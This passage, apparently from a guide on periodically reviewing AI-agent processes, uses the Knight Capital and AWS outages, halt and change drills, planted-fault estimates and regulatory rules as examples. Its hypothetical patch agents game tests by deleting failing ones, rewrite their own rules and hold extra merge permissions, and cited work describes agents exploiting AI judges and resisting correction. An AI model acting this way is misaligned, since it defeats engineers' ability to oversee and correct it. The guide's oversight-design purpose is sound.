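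In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. On 1 August the eighth server received orders with the reused setting, started Power Peg and kept sending orders to the exchanges without counting what it had already traded.

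Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". These emails were warnings, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't display limits, sounded no alarms and fell behind when volumes were high. Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its engineers looked for the fault while the orders continued.

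One of their attempts made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the reused setting, which now activated Power Peg on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. If the losses had built up evenly, a stop after five minutes would have limited them to roughly $50 million. Some financial regulators now require trading firms to have a kill function for such cases.

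Knight carried out periodic reviews, but neither its first assessment nor the later ones considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. The first assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The reviewers also had to spend a good deal of time correcting the firm's written description of its controls before they could evaluate any of them. In October 2011, another Knight system had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight made changes to prevent that error but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

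A quarterly review would probably not have caught the missing code on the eighth server, because Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, only five days before the loss. The SEC points to a simpler remedy, having a second person check the installation.

Reviewers had seven years to find Power Peg on the servers and notice that its counter was broken. They might have noted it and left it alone, since old software is full of unused code. A halt drill would have been harder to ignore, because as soon as someone asked an engineer to stop SMARS, the firm would have learned that it had no procedure for doing so.

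### Running a change drill

Knight's engineers rolled back the change by removing the new code, as many engineers would try first. The old version was dangerous because its surroundings had changed since it last ran. A change drill should therefore include a rollback and test it under current conditions.

The change should be small, real and useful, with a mild worst case. In the patch process, an engineer could add a rule that sends every patch to the invoice code to a person. If she gets it wrong in the cautious direction, the queue grows. The drill has seven steps:

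1. She writes down what the change should do, what else might depend on it and how she will undo it. If 5% of patches touch invoices, she should expect about six more a day in the queue, or an hour of reading.
2. She saves the current version of the instruction file and of any settings that work with it.
3. She tests the rule on the 30 traced cases. It should select the invoice patches and leave the others alone.
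4. She applies the rule to a tenth of incoming bug reports.
5. She confirms that the agents are using it by following a new invoice bug through the process.
6. She rolls the change back, confirms that the earlier behaviour returns, and then applies the rule again, this time to all reports.
7. The next morning, she checks that the rule is still there and still works.

An engineer who doesn't normally edit the rules should make the change. Otherwise the drill will only test what the most experienced engineer can do.

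Applying a change gradually limits the harm if it is wrong. Cloudflare's change of 5 December reached its whole network within seconds. The company has since built a tool that releases such changes in stages, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically if they cause problems. But a gradual release gives few chances to test a rule about something uncommon. At a tenth of the volume, the agents would produce an invoice patch only about once every two days, so the outsider should submit a test bug rather than wait for a real one.

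The fifth step checks that a change has reached the running process and not just the file. In Kubernetes, an edit to a scheduled task applies only to jobs that start afterwards, and jobs already running continue under the old version. If the engineer looked only at those jobs, she might conclude that her rule had failed. Permission changes can fail in a similar way, with worse consequences. Reid and colleagues warn that when someone withdraws a permission during a long task, the withdrawal has to interrupt the agents. If the software checks permissions only when a task begins, an agent can keep using a permission it no longer has.

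Rolling back a rule doesn't undo what the agents did while it was in force. Restoring last quarter's instruction file would bring back the old billing rule, but the patches released under the newer rule would stay in the product. The rollback instructions should also explain how to find and reverse those patches.

Monitoring can't replace the last step, because a slightly shorter queue may be the only sign that the agents have deleted the rule. If an engineer finds the rule gone in the morning, she can't control the process while the agents have permission to edit it. The head of engineering needs to know this before deciding whether the process continues.

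### The AWS outage of October 2025

Unlike Knight's engineers, who had trouble stopping an automated process, engineers at AWS faced one that had stopped by itself and couldn't restart. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* is the company's own account and leaves out anything AWS preferred not to publish, but it gives times for most of the delays.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. One automated component, the Planner, writes plans listing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another component, the Enactor, apply the plans.

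On the night of 19 October, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it applied the plan, another Enactor had applied a much newer one. The slow Enactor overwrote the new plan with the old. The other Enactor was then deleting outdated plans and deleted this one, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region. The deletion also left every Enactor unable to apply another plan, so people had to repair the automation by hand.

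The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified the cause after 50 minutes. After another 37 minutes they had a temporary fix that repaired some of the internal tools they needed for the recovery. They restored all the DNS information at 2:25 a.m., two hours and 37 minutes after the start.

The outage lasted fourteen and a half hours, until 2:20 p.m., and nearly twelve of those hours came after the original fault was gone. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect, but there were so many servers that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added more work to the queue. AWS says this situation had "no established operational recovery procedure". Engineers tried several remedies before they slowed the incoming work and restarted selected machines, nearly two hours after DNS was back.

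Later that morning, an automatic health check began misjudging working equipment as faulty and removing it from service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic removal, which resolved the connection errors, and they switched it on again at 2:09 p.m. They could do this because the automatic removal was built to be turned off separately.

A periodic review would probably have missed the original fault. The fault required an unlikely coincidence of timing, and traces from ordinary days would have shown the Enactors working correctly. A reviewer might have asked what happens if a plan becomes outdated after the check, but she could have asked hundreds of equally reasonable questions about a system of that size.

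Reviewers had a better chance of finding the missing recovery procedure. They could have asked the team how it would restart the server-management system after losing the database. They might also have noticed that tools needed for repairs depended on the service being repaired. A small rehearsal might still have succeeded, because the collapse depended on the number of servers. AWS is now adding that recovery to its existing large-scale tests.

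After the outage, AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. It said it would switch them back on only after it had fixed the fault and added protection against incorrect plans.

### Deciding whether the process continues

The head of engineering can make the same decision about the patch process as AWS made about its DNS automation, or a milder one. She has four options and can combine them.

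| Decision | When it fits | In the patch process |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The operators can explain every step that could do harm, and both drills worked | Extend the authorisation until after the next review |
| Simplify | The process has parts that nobody needs or can keep track of | Stop patching the app that the company will retire in spring |
| Narrow permissions | The process can do more than it needs to, or more than people can undo | Stop the merge account from editing release settings, and the agents from editing the rules for tests and risk |
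| Stop until someone can explain it | Nobody understands a step that could do serious harm, or nobody can stop the process | Stop automatic merging while an engineer investigates |

Given the findings so far, letting the process continue unchanged would be hard to justify. The agents' own rules on failing tests and billing code are still in force, and the merge account can still edit release settings. The head of engineering would probably reverse both rules, narrow the account's permissions and then let the process continue. If the halt drill had also failed, she would need to stop automatic merging until the engineers had repaired the halt mechanism and repeated the drill.

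Simplifying takes more work, but it makes the next review easier. At the rate of change assumed earlier, cutting the process from twelve steps to six would raise the chance that no step has changed after 13 weeks from about 4% to about 21%. The gain depends on removing decisions and dependencies as well as steps on the process map. If the engineers combine two steps into one that does the same work, they have just as much to remember.

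A stop can be partial. The agents could still collect bug reports, reproduce faults and draft patches, while a person approves every merge. The three engineers can approve 36 patches a day, so the agents would have to work at 30% of their usual volume. Users would wait longer for fixes, but three times as many bugs would get fixed as in a full stop. This is safe only if the engineers have confirmed that the agents can't merge by themselves.

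The head of engineering should decide herself whether the process continues, after hearing from the engineers and the outsider. The engineers have reasons to keep it running, because stopping it would leave them to deal with the bugs, and the outsider doesn't have to live with the consequences. If an engineer disagrees with the decision, the record should include the engineer's reasons.

Knight's records show why the wording matters. In March 2012 its chief executive signed an annual certification that was supposed to confirm the firm's controls complied with the SEC's rule, but it stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying. The SEC found that the error was unintentional and that the chief executive hadn't noticed it. Eight senior employees had signed statements with a similar error. A note that "the quarterly review took place and the stop procedure is in place" would have the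 same weakness, because it would be true even if the stop command pointed to a dead server.

The record of the decision should therefore contain:

- the version of the settings, permissions and instructions that the reviewers examined;
- the times from the halt drill, and anything that kept running;
- the result of the change drill, including the rollback and the check the next morning;
- every step that nobody could explain, with the name of the person investigating it;
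- each change that no person chose, and whether to keep or reverse it;
- the decision, the reasons for it and who made it;
- any conditions, each with an owner and a deadline;
- the date on which the authorisation expires.

Each condition also needs a consequence if it isn't met. If the engineers have until Friday to remove the merge account's extra permission, the record should state that automatic merging stops on Friday unless someone has confirmed the removal in the access system.

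## How reviews fail, and how to tell whether one worked

The three engineers could fill in the whole review record in an afternoon by copying last quarter's and changing the dates. Nobody would learn anything, and the head of engineering might not notice, because the records of good and bad reviews can look much alike.

### Six ways a review goes wrong

A review can become a formality without anyone deciding that it should. The first review finds a lot and the second finds less. By the fourth, the engineers work together and look at the map while they draw the process, because drawing it alone takes longer. A review that finds no surprises is a sign of this decline. At the rate of change assumed earlier, all twelve steps stay the same for 13 weeks only about 4% of the time, so only about one review in 25 should find that nothing has changed. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can weaken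 long before any particular failure gets past it, so a quarter without incidents doesn't prove that the review works either. The remedy is to extend the agents' authorisation only on evidence that people can't honestly produce without doing the work, such as dated predictions and a timed stop.

Reviewers may also read the map instead of examining the process, because the map is shorter and tidier than the logs. Their corrections then mostly concern wording, and no log entry or setting backs them up. The outsider can discourage this by planting false statements in the map, a test described below.

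If every finding is about a bad patch and none is about a rule, a permission or an account, the reviewers have checked only outputs, which amounts to an error audit with far too small a sample. For each bad patch, they should also record which rule allowed it and whether that rule is still in force.

When only one expert understands the process, she answers every question, and the team postpones the review if she is on leave. To expose this, Reid and colleagues suggest picking completed pieces of work and asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why, on what evidence, and where a person could have intervened. The tester records how accurate they are, how long they take, which handoffs between agents they miss, and how confident they feel. In the patch process, the outsider could give the same case to each engineer separately. If one needs ten minutes while the other two need an hour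 and overlook the second agent's criticism, the company depends on one person. For the next quarter, the other two should do the tracing and the drills while she only answers questions.

Findings that nobody acts on reappear in the next review, in nearly the same words. Each review should start with the previous review's findings, and the outside reviewer should check the repairs in the live settings instead of asking whether someone made them. Long lists make the problem worse, because three engineers can't fix thirty things on top of their ordinary work. The head of engineering should choose the few that matter most and accept in writing that the rest won't be fixed.

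Finally, the company may reward reviewers for letting the process run. The warning signs are a bonus that depends on the number of merged patches, or a long series of reviews that led to no restrictions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the people who oversee a system shouldn't benefit from approving its work, and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. The engineers own the patch process, so the company can't fully separate them from it, but it can stop paying them by the patch. It can also treat a failed halt drill as a useful discovery, because engineers who expect blame will rehearse in private the day before. If the head of engineering has promised the board twice as many releases, somebody else should share the decision on whether the process continues.

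### Shortcuts that experienced developers take

Even people who know agents well check plans and outputs instead of the work itself. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. They recruited through professional contacts and referrals, and accepted only people who used software agents at work at least once a week. Twelve used them daily, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. The interviewer asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and let them explain oversight in their own terms.

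Much of the oversight came before the agent started. The developers set limits on what it could do, drafted plans with it and split large tasks into small ones. They rarely watched an agent while it ran. Most of what they described was checking afterwards, and there they relied on four shortcuts:

- They took the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. One developer looked at the plan and the result and didn't care what happened in between.
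- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that with good enough tests nobody would need to look at the code at all.
- They skimmed code, explanations and summaries for signs of trouble.
- They trusted agents more in areas they didn't know. One had released a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier. Another gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when they agreed.

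Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since agents produce more than anyone can read closely. That seems fair for daily work. In the patch process, though, reviewers who used the first two would miss what went wrong, because the agents raised their pass rate by deleting tests and no plan the engineers approved mentioned the deletions. A quarterly review is useful partly because people have set aside the time to work without these shortcuts.

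One anecdote from the interviews supports the change drill. A developer spent quite a while working out how to change something as small as a font size in code an agent had written, because the code was unfamiliar.

The study shows that capable people take these shortcuts, but not how often they do so or how many errors they miss as a result. Twelve of the participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, who relied on participants' own accounts of their habits. The participants also mostly gave agents small tasks, which are easier to check than a process that runs unattended for 90 days.

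### Protecting the reviewers' judgement

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment. It isn't fully independent of the interview study, because Samir Passi co-wrote both and the position paper cites the interviews as evidence.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce more than a person can follow, so she skims, gets less practice in judging the work, and approves more as her judgement weakens. They then describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on people's approvals, the agents may come to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that look simple, even if nobody intends this. The patch agents could drift the same way without retraining, because they edit their instruction file after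 failures, and a rejected patch counts as a failure. They might end up describing patches more reassuringly instead of writing better ones. The paper presents the loop as a risk and doesn't show it happening.

Many of the proposed remedies are for live approval, but several suit periodic review. Planted errors, audits of past decisions, staff rotation and separation of roles don't depend on how alert the reviewer is, so they still help after her judgement has slipped. The paper also recommends regular practice without AI (like the weekly bug that each engineer fixes by hand) and checking agents' summaries against raw logs.

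Other remedies measure the reviewers. It is a bad sign if they spend less time but approve as much as before, if review time doesn't rise with the complexity of the work, or if they stop asking for more evidence when the stakes go up. For a quarterly review, the outsider could compare the hours spent with the number of changes to the process. If the engineers took seven hours to trace 30 cases after three changes, but only three hours to trace 30 cases after ten changes, they have probably begun to skim. Mitchell and colleagues concede that such measurements are a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to game them. For example, an engineer who knows that managers count her hours can leave a trace open over lunch to raise her total. The figures will be more reliable if they stay within the review team.

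Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions and asks for authorisation partway through a long plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They also cite user reports and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. This is thin support for a claim about lasting decline. The experiments on pilots' skills are stronger evidence, though they come from another field.

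They argue that better tools are necessary but not enough to solve the problem. An explanation helps only a reader who still has the judgement to assess it, and it can increase trust in a wrong answer. A better display can't make up for an exhausting shift or an unqualified reviewer.

The last objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such AI, and that training on human preferences relies on raters whose judgement may have declined. The second point will persuade only readers who already accept that judgement declines.

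### Planting false statements in the process map

A list of discrepancies shows what reviewers found but not how much they missed. Planted faults can be used to estimate that. Before the review, the outsider changes ten facts in a copy of the process map. She might write that the agents rerun a failing test three times, leave out one of the merge account's permissions, or name the wrong person as the one who can revoke a credential. She seals a list of the changes, and the engineers compare the copy with the running process. She can tell them that the copy contains planted faults, because any extra care they take will also apply to the real ones.

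If planted and real faults are equally hard to spot, then

real faults in the map ≈ real faults found × planted faults / planted faults found

Say the engineers find 6 of the 10 planted faults and 9 real ones. They caught 60% of the planted faults, so the 9 are probably about 60% of the real ones. That gives an estimate of 9 × 10 / 6 = 15 real faults, 6 of which they missed.

The outsider must plant the faults in the copy, not in the live process, given Bainbridge's warning about artificial failures. Afterwards she has to use her list to remove all ten faults, or the test will have damaged the map.

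The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about difficulty. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, trace the method to work by Mills in 1972 and explain that it often misleads because people tend to plant faults that are simple to define and overlook some kinds that occur naturally. In software, the method has estimated the number of remaining easy errors well but the number of hard ones badly. If the engineers catch 60% of planted faults but only 30% of real ones, their 9 findings mean that there were 30 real faults and they missed 21.

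In their own experiment, Aurigemma and Panko asked people to inspect spreadsheets that contained students' genuine mistakes, and the success rates were comparable to those in earlier studies with planted errors. Two checking programs, however, were almost useless on the genuine mistakes, whereas three of four programs in an earlier study had scored between 65% and 84% on planted errors. The programs differed between the studies, so the comparison is only suggestive, but tests with planted errors may overstate how well software performs more than they overstate how well people do.

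The outsider can make the faults she plants more realistic by copying the kinds that the last review found. In the patch process, these were a changed data format, two rewritten rules and an extra permission. She should include omissions, because a missing line is usually harder to notice than a wrong one.

Ten planted faults also give only a very rough estimate of the detection rate. Finding 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, at 95% confidence. The total number of real faults could therefore be as low as 10 or as high as 34, before allowing for luck in finding the 9 real ones. Even a perfect 10 out of 10 is compatible with a rate as low as 69%. Pooling four quarters narrows the range, so that 24 out of 40 gives roughly 43% to 75%. A team that finds two of ten should repeat the comparison, but the difference between six and seven is too small to be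 informative. Six is also an ordinary result, since Aurigemma and Panko report that software engineers inspecting code find only about 40% to 60% of errors on average, which is why companies inspect in teams.

The engineers can also estimate how many faults they missed without planting anything, by checking the map separately and comparing lists. Suppose one finds 8 real faults, another finds 6, and 4 are on both lists. The second engineer found half of the first one's faults, so her 6 are probably about half of all the faults, which puts the total at about 12. Together they found 10, so about 2 remain. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes this method, called capture-recapture, which requires the inspectors to detect faults independently. Colleagues who share an outdated mental model will overlook the same faults, so their lists will match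 well and the estimate will be too low. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014), the method also needs at least four inspectors to give suitable results, and the patch process has only three engineers.

### Whether reviews give false assurance

A sceptic might accept all these tests and still think that the review does harm by making a bad process look safe. Green (2021) makes this case about governments in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which examines 41 policies from around the world. Twenty of the policies restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

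Green finds two flaws in them. The first is that most research suggests people can't do what the policies ask. Police in London, for instance, judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants, and so detained more people. (He also cites one evaluation in which child-welfare staff did override many of an algorithm's errors.)

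The second flaw is that a promise of oversight leads people to accept a faulty system and moves the blame to whoever operates it. After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green defines human oversight as judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular decision, so his evidence on the first flaw is about approving individual decisions and doesn't show that periodic reviews fail. The second flaw applies fully to periodic reviews. A company could cite its quarterly reviews whenever someone asked whether agents should merge code that nobody has read, then blame the three engineers when a patch did harm.

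He would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the algorithm. An agency would have to justify using it at all, show evidence that people can oversee it in the proposed way, and win public approval. Until then, everyone should presume the oversight doesn't work. The head of engineering can apply the same reasoning by asking whether she would allow automatic merging if the review caught nothing. If she wouldn't, a review every 90 days can't make it acceptable, because harmful patches will have reached users long before the review. She also shouldn't rely on the review until the drills and planted faults have produced results.

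### Whether automated work will outgrow any review

In the preprint *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) argues that people won't be able to keep up with AI agents that do AI research. He imagines 10,000 agents that each produce about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand researchers reading full time at 250 words a minute would get through about 100 million words a day, so the agents would produce roughly 10,000 times as much as the researchers could read. If computing capacity keeps growing at about 3.3 times a year, that ratio will reach a million after four years.

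An automated overseer would therefore have to condense the work by a factor of at least 10,000 before any person saw it. Lermen points out that people would have to trust this overseer, and building a trustworthy one is an unsolved problem in alignment research. He also expects people to stop double-checking once the first few summaries turn out to be right.

Lermen's figures are rough, but even if he overestimates the ratio a hundredfold, the agents would still write a hundred times as much as a thousand people could read. His case is convincing as an argument against reading everything, though nobody needs to read every word an agent writes.

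The effort a periodic review takes depends mainly on how many steps, rules and permissions a process has and how often they change, because reviewers don't have to read everything. If the patch agents went from 120 patches a day to 12,000 with the same steps, the engineers would still draw twelve steps, trace 30 cases and test one stop command. But at 500 merges an hour, a fault that took seven and a half hours to stop would let through 3,750 bad patches instead of 38.

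This reply fails if the agents also change the process faster. If each step had a 20% chance of changing in a week instead of 2%, the chance that all twelve would stay the same for a week would be only about 7% (0.8^12), and no practical schedule would keep the engineers up to date. The company would have to limit how often agents may change the rules, or accept that nobody understands the process. Lermen's objection is therefore strongest in AI research, where improving the process is often the purpose of the work. His worst case is a highly capable system that resists being corrected or replaced, and a successful halt drill with today's agents is weak evidence that people could stop such a system.

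### Whether AI reviewers will do it better

An AI reviewer can read all 10,800 patches, doesn't get bored and will probably improve every year. It may well become better than people at finding errors, and a company should use it wherever it is better.

Results with older software suggest comparing which kinds of error people and programs find, as well as how many. Aurigemma and Panko describe a 2004 experiment by Warren Anderson in which 65 people and 11 checking programs looked for 15 errors planted in a spreadsheet. People found 37% of them on average, and the programs 27%. The programs were far better at spotting a number stored as text (82% against 15%), while people were far better at noticing that a formula left out a variable (58% against 18%). Today's language models are very different from those programs, but a company can run the same comparison before it replaces any human reviewers.

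Adding a second AI reviewer may help less than it seems to. Reid and colleagues warn that an AI judge can make the same errors as the system it judges, or be too agreeable towards it, and that agents trained on a judge's scores can learn to exploit its weaknesses. Two reviewers that each miss 20% of the 108 faulty patches assumed earlier would both miss about 4 if their misses were unrelated, but about 22 if they missed the same patches. The developer who felt safer when two agents agreed had no way to tell which situation applied.

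Keeping people able to act is a separate purpose that better error detection doesn't serve. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that people can play in automated systems, and put correcting errors and providing resilience in different categories. Even if an AI reviewer reported every discrepancy within a minute, the engineers might still not know how to run the process without the agents. If the AI reviewer broke down, or disagreed with the patch agents about a dangerous patch, somebody would have to decide what to do. The company can therefore give the error audit to AI and keep the predictions, the drills and the final decision for people.

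How much this matters depends on whether anyone will ever need to step in. If a process can stop for a month without harm, a tested stop command may be enough, and there is little reason to keep three engineers able to repair it. Payroll and the repair of software a hospital uses can't stop for that long.

### What an outsider should ask for

An auditor, a customer or a new head of engineering usually arrives after the review is over. Besides the written record of the decision, she should ask to see:

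- the engineers' written predictions, dated before anyone opened the traces, with the wrong answers left in;
- the process map before and after, with a setting or log entry beside each correction, and the number of planted faults the engineers found;
- the logs behind the halt-drill times, kept where the agents can't edit them;
- the version history of the change drill;
- the findings of the previous review, each with proof of the repair or of the consequence for missing the deadline;
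- any restriction the reviews have led to that someone involved would have preferred to avoid.

A language model could write convincing versions of most of these documents in a few minutes, so she should also check some of them against the systems they describe. She can look up where the stop command points and whether the merge account still has its extra permission. Then she can choose an engineer and a recent case herself, repeat the prediction test, and ask how the engineer would change the rule the agents followed.

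## What regulated industries and governments require

Reactor operators in the United States have to pass a test every year showing that they understand their plant and can carry out the right actions. The test is much like the prediction exercise and the drills for the patch process. Most other rules for systems already in operation are less demanding. They require someone to check at set intervals that equipment, documents and controls still meet a standard, but largely leave companies to find out whether their staff still understand what they run.

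### Nuclear power

The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide SSG-25, *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), describes a review of all important aspects of a plant's safety, typically done every ten years. National law determines whether a plant must carry one out.

Plants also hold routine reviews, and special ones after incidents. GRS's *DS535*, a page on which a German nuclear safety organisation tracks the guide's revision, explains that these aren't enough because each has a narrow focus and typically misses the cumulative effect of many modifications. The patch agents' rules on failing tests and billing code are a small example of this effect, since they did more harm together than either could alone.

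The IAEA has asked member states to comment on a draft of the revision, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*. The draft keeps the ten-year interval and lists ten developments likely within that time, such as new safety standards, ageing equipment and accumulated modifications. Another is a change in the number, competence or experience of the staff; the 2013 guide mentioned experience but not competence. The draft also warns that a longer interval could mean losing the direct knowledge people gained in the previous review. It gives no calculation for the interval, though, and the same list could support eight years or twelve.

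The reviewers work through 14 safety factors:

- **Plant:** its design, its actual condition, whether equipment would work in the conditions it might face, and ageing.
- **Safety analysis:** two kinds of accident analysis (deterministic and probabilistic) and an analysis of hazards.
- **Performance:** the plant's own safety record, and lessons from operating experience.
- **Management:** organisation and safety culture, operating limits and procedures, human factors, and emergency planning.
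- **Environment:** the plant's radiological impact on its surroundings.

The company that runs the plant is responsible for the review. It agrees on the scope with the regulator beforehand, and the regulator examines the results. The review checks for drift, since reviewers record a negative finding when practice at the plant doesn't match its own documents. They also have to consider the 14 factors together, because two weaknesses that are acceptable separately can be unacceptable in combination.

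Under human factors, reviewers look at staffing, refresher training and policies for keeping knowledge in the organisation. They also ask whether people could carry out the actions that the safety analysis assumes. The draft suggests using outside specialists for this part of the review because an organisation has trouble judging its own staff objectively. But the reviewers assess the training programme, not each operator, so a plant could do well even if a particular operator had forgotten how the cooling system works.

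US rules deal with the individual operator separately. Under eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, part of the federal code of regulations, each operator holds a personal licence with conditions:

- She has to pass a written examination and an annual operating test, in which she demonstrates both understanding and the ability to act. The written examination comes every two years, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC.
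- She has to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts in the job each quarter. If she falls short, she must complete 40 hours under another operator's direction, including a full tour of the plant, before she resumes.
- By default, her training has to include a plant shutdown and a loss of electrical power every year, and a malfunction of an automatic control system every two years. She can practise on a simulator if it closely resembles her own plant. The regulator may approve a differently designed programme.
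- She has to know about changes to the plant's design and procedures.

If a plant worker fails the examination, the regulator can require more training before she returns to duty. The plant keeps her examination answers, which are much better evidence than a note that she attended a course.

The working-time condition requires seven eight-hour shifts, or 56 hours, a quarter, which is a lot by the standards of the patch process. The quarterly review and the two half-day sessions would take each software engineer 24 hours. If she also fixed one bug a week by hand, at two hours each, her total would be 50 hours. But a reactor operator spends the required hours running the plant, while the engineer would spend nearly half of hers examining records.

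### Chemical plants

OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* is a US workplace safety rule for plants that hold dangerous substances above set quantities. It separates several duties that a company might otherwise combine in one meeting.

At least every five years, a team must update the hazard analysis, which identifies what could go wrong and what would prevent it, so that it matches the current process. The team needs expertise in engineering and operations and must include an employee with experience of that process. Every year, the employer must certify that the operating procedures are current and accurate. Every three years, at least one person who knows the process must audit whether the plant complies with the rule.

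A plant can pass one of these checks and fail another. For instance, the patch process might have an accurate map that shows the agents deleting tests, and its three engineers might have followed every company procedure. The process would then pass both certification and a compliance audit. Only the hazard analysis would cover what happens when the agents delete a correct test.

OSHA also requires refresher training at least every three years to make sure each operator understands the current procedures. The employer must record the date and how it verified that the operator understood the training. This verification does test operators, but the employer chooses the method, so a ten-question quiz might satisfy an inspector as well as a demonstration at the controls.

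The rule on changes may be the most useful part for anyone running AI agents. Before changing the process, unless it is only replacing a part with one that meets the same design specification, the employer must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, the procedures that need revision, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. The employer must also train affected employees before the changed part starts up. With a form that had a space for the end date, somebody could at least have seen when to remove the merge account's one-afternoon permission.

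Plants have to write down in advance when an emergency shutdown is necessary and make qualified operators responsible for shutting down. They also have to inspect and test the shutdown equipment at a frequency based on the manufacturer's recommendations, good engineering practice and the plant's own experience.

When the original technical information about an old plant no longer exists, OSHA lets the employer reconstruct it during the hazard analysis, in enough detail to support that analysis. Naur, who thought that a program's theory is lost with the team that built it, would have doubted that a reconstruction could recover much. Allowing it is probably a regulator's only practical option, since few companies would scrap a working plant because its designers had retired.

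### Medicines and trading

Annex 11 of the EU's good manufacturing practice guidelines covers computerised systems used by drug manufacturers. Under the 2011 version, companies should evaluate these systems periodically to confirm that they remain valid and compliant. The evaluation covers, where appropriate, the system's current functions, incidents, upgrade history, performance, reliability, security and validation reports. Annex 11 sets no interval for these evaluations, and they don't include checking whether anyone can still explain the system.

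Annex 11 has been under revision since a concept paper in 2022, according to *Annex 11 Draft* (2025). The European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* covered the new text and a proposed Annex 22 on artificial intelligence. According to the Irish medicines regulator, HPRA (2026), the consultation on Annex 11 ended on 7 October 2025 and the text was still a draft in late May 2026. GMP Publishing's *EMA new plans for the EU GMP guide* lists the amendment for the last quarter of 2026. A manufacturer should therefore work from the 2011 text until a final version takes effect, and use the draft to prepare.

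Trading firms have a shorter review interval because their systems can do great damage in minutes. EU Regulation 2017/589 requires a firm that trades by algorithm to assess itself every year. The assessment covers its algorithms and trading systems, how it approves and governs them, its business continuity plans, and its overall compliance. The risk management function writes a validation report with help from technical staff, internal audit checks the report, and senior management approves it.

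The firm also needs a "kill functionality", which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. To use this selectively, the firm has to know which algorithm and which trader or client was responsible for each order.

Each year the firm has to test its systems with twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. Doubling the peak load would also improve a halt drill, because some recovery problems appear only at high volume. If the patch process once merged 200 patches in a day, the engineers could rehearse the stop and restart with a simulated load of 400.

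The EU regulation requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work and to be in contact with somebody who can use the kill functionality. That is a reasonable minimum for people who have to recognise trouble and phone the right colleague, but the colleague would need to understand the algorithms better.

In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers that give customers access to markets to review the effectiveness of their risk controls at least once a year. The chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. Knight Capital was subject to this rule in 2012.

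### The requirements compared

| Rule | Interval | What people examine | Who does it | Does it test operators' understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA guide, nuclear plants | About 10 years | 14 safety factors | The plant's operating company, with review by the regulator | No. It examines training and staffing |
| US reactor operators' licences | 1 year for the operating test, 2 for the written examination | What each operator knows and can do | The plant, under a programme the regulator approved, or the regulator | Yes |
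| OSHA, hazard analysis | 5 years | Whether the analysis matches the current process | A team with an employee who knows the process | No |
| OSHA, operating procedures | 1 year | Whether they are current and accurate | The employer | No |
| OSHA, refresher training | 3 years | Whether each operator understands the procedures | The employer | Yes, by a method the employer chooses |
| OSHA, compliance audit | 3 years | Whether the plant follows the rule | At least one person who knows the process | No |
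| Annex 11 (2011), EU medicines | Periodic, with no set number of years | Functions, incidents, upgrades, security, validation | The manufacturer | No |
| Regulation 2017/589, EU algorithmic trading | 1 year | Algorithms, governance, continuity plans, compliance | Risk management, internal audit, senior management | Only a general understanding among compliance staff |
| SEC Rule 15c3-5, US market access | 1 year | Whether risk controls are effective | The broker, with the chief executive's certificate | No |

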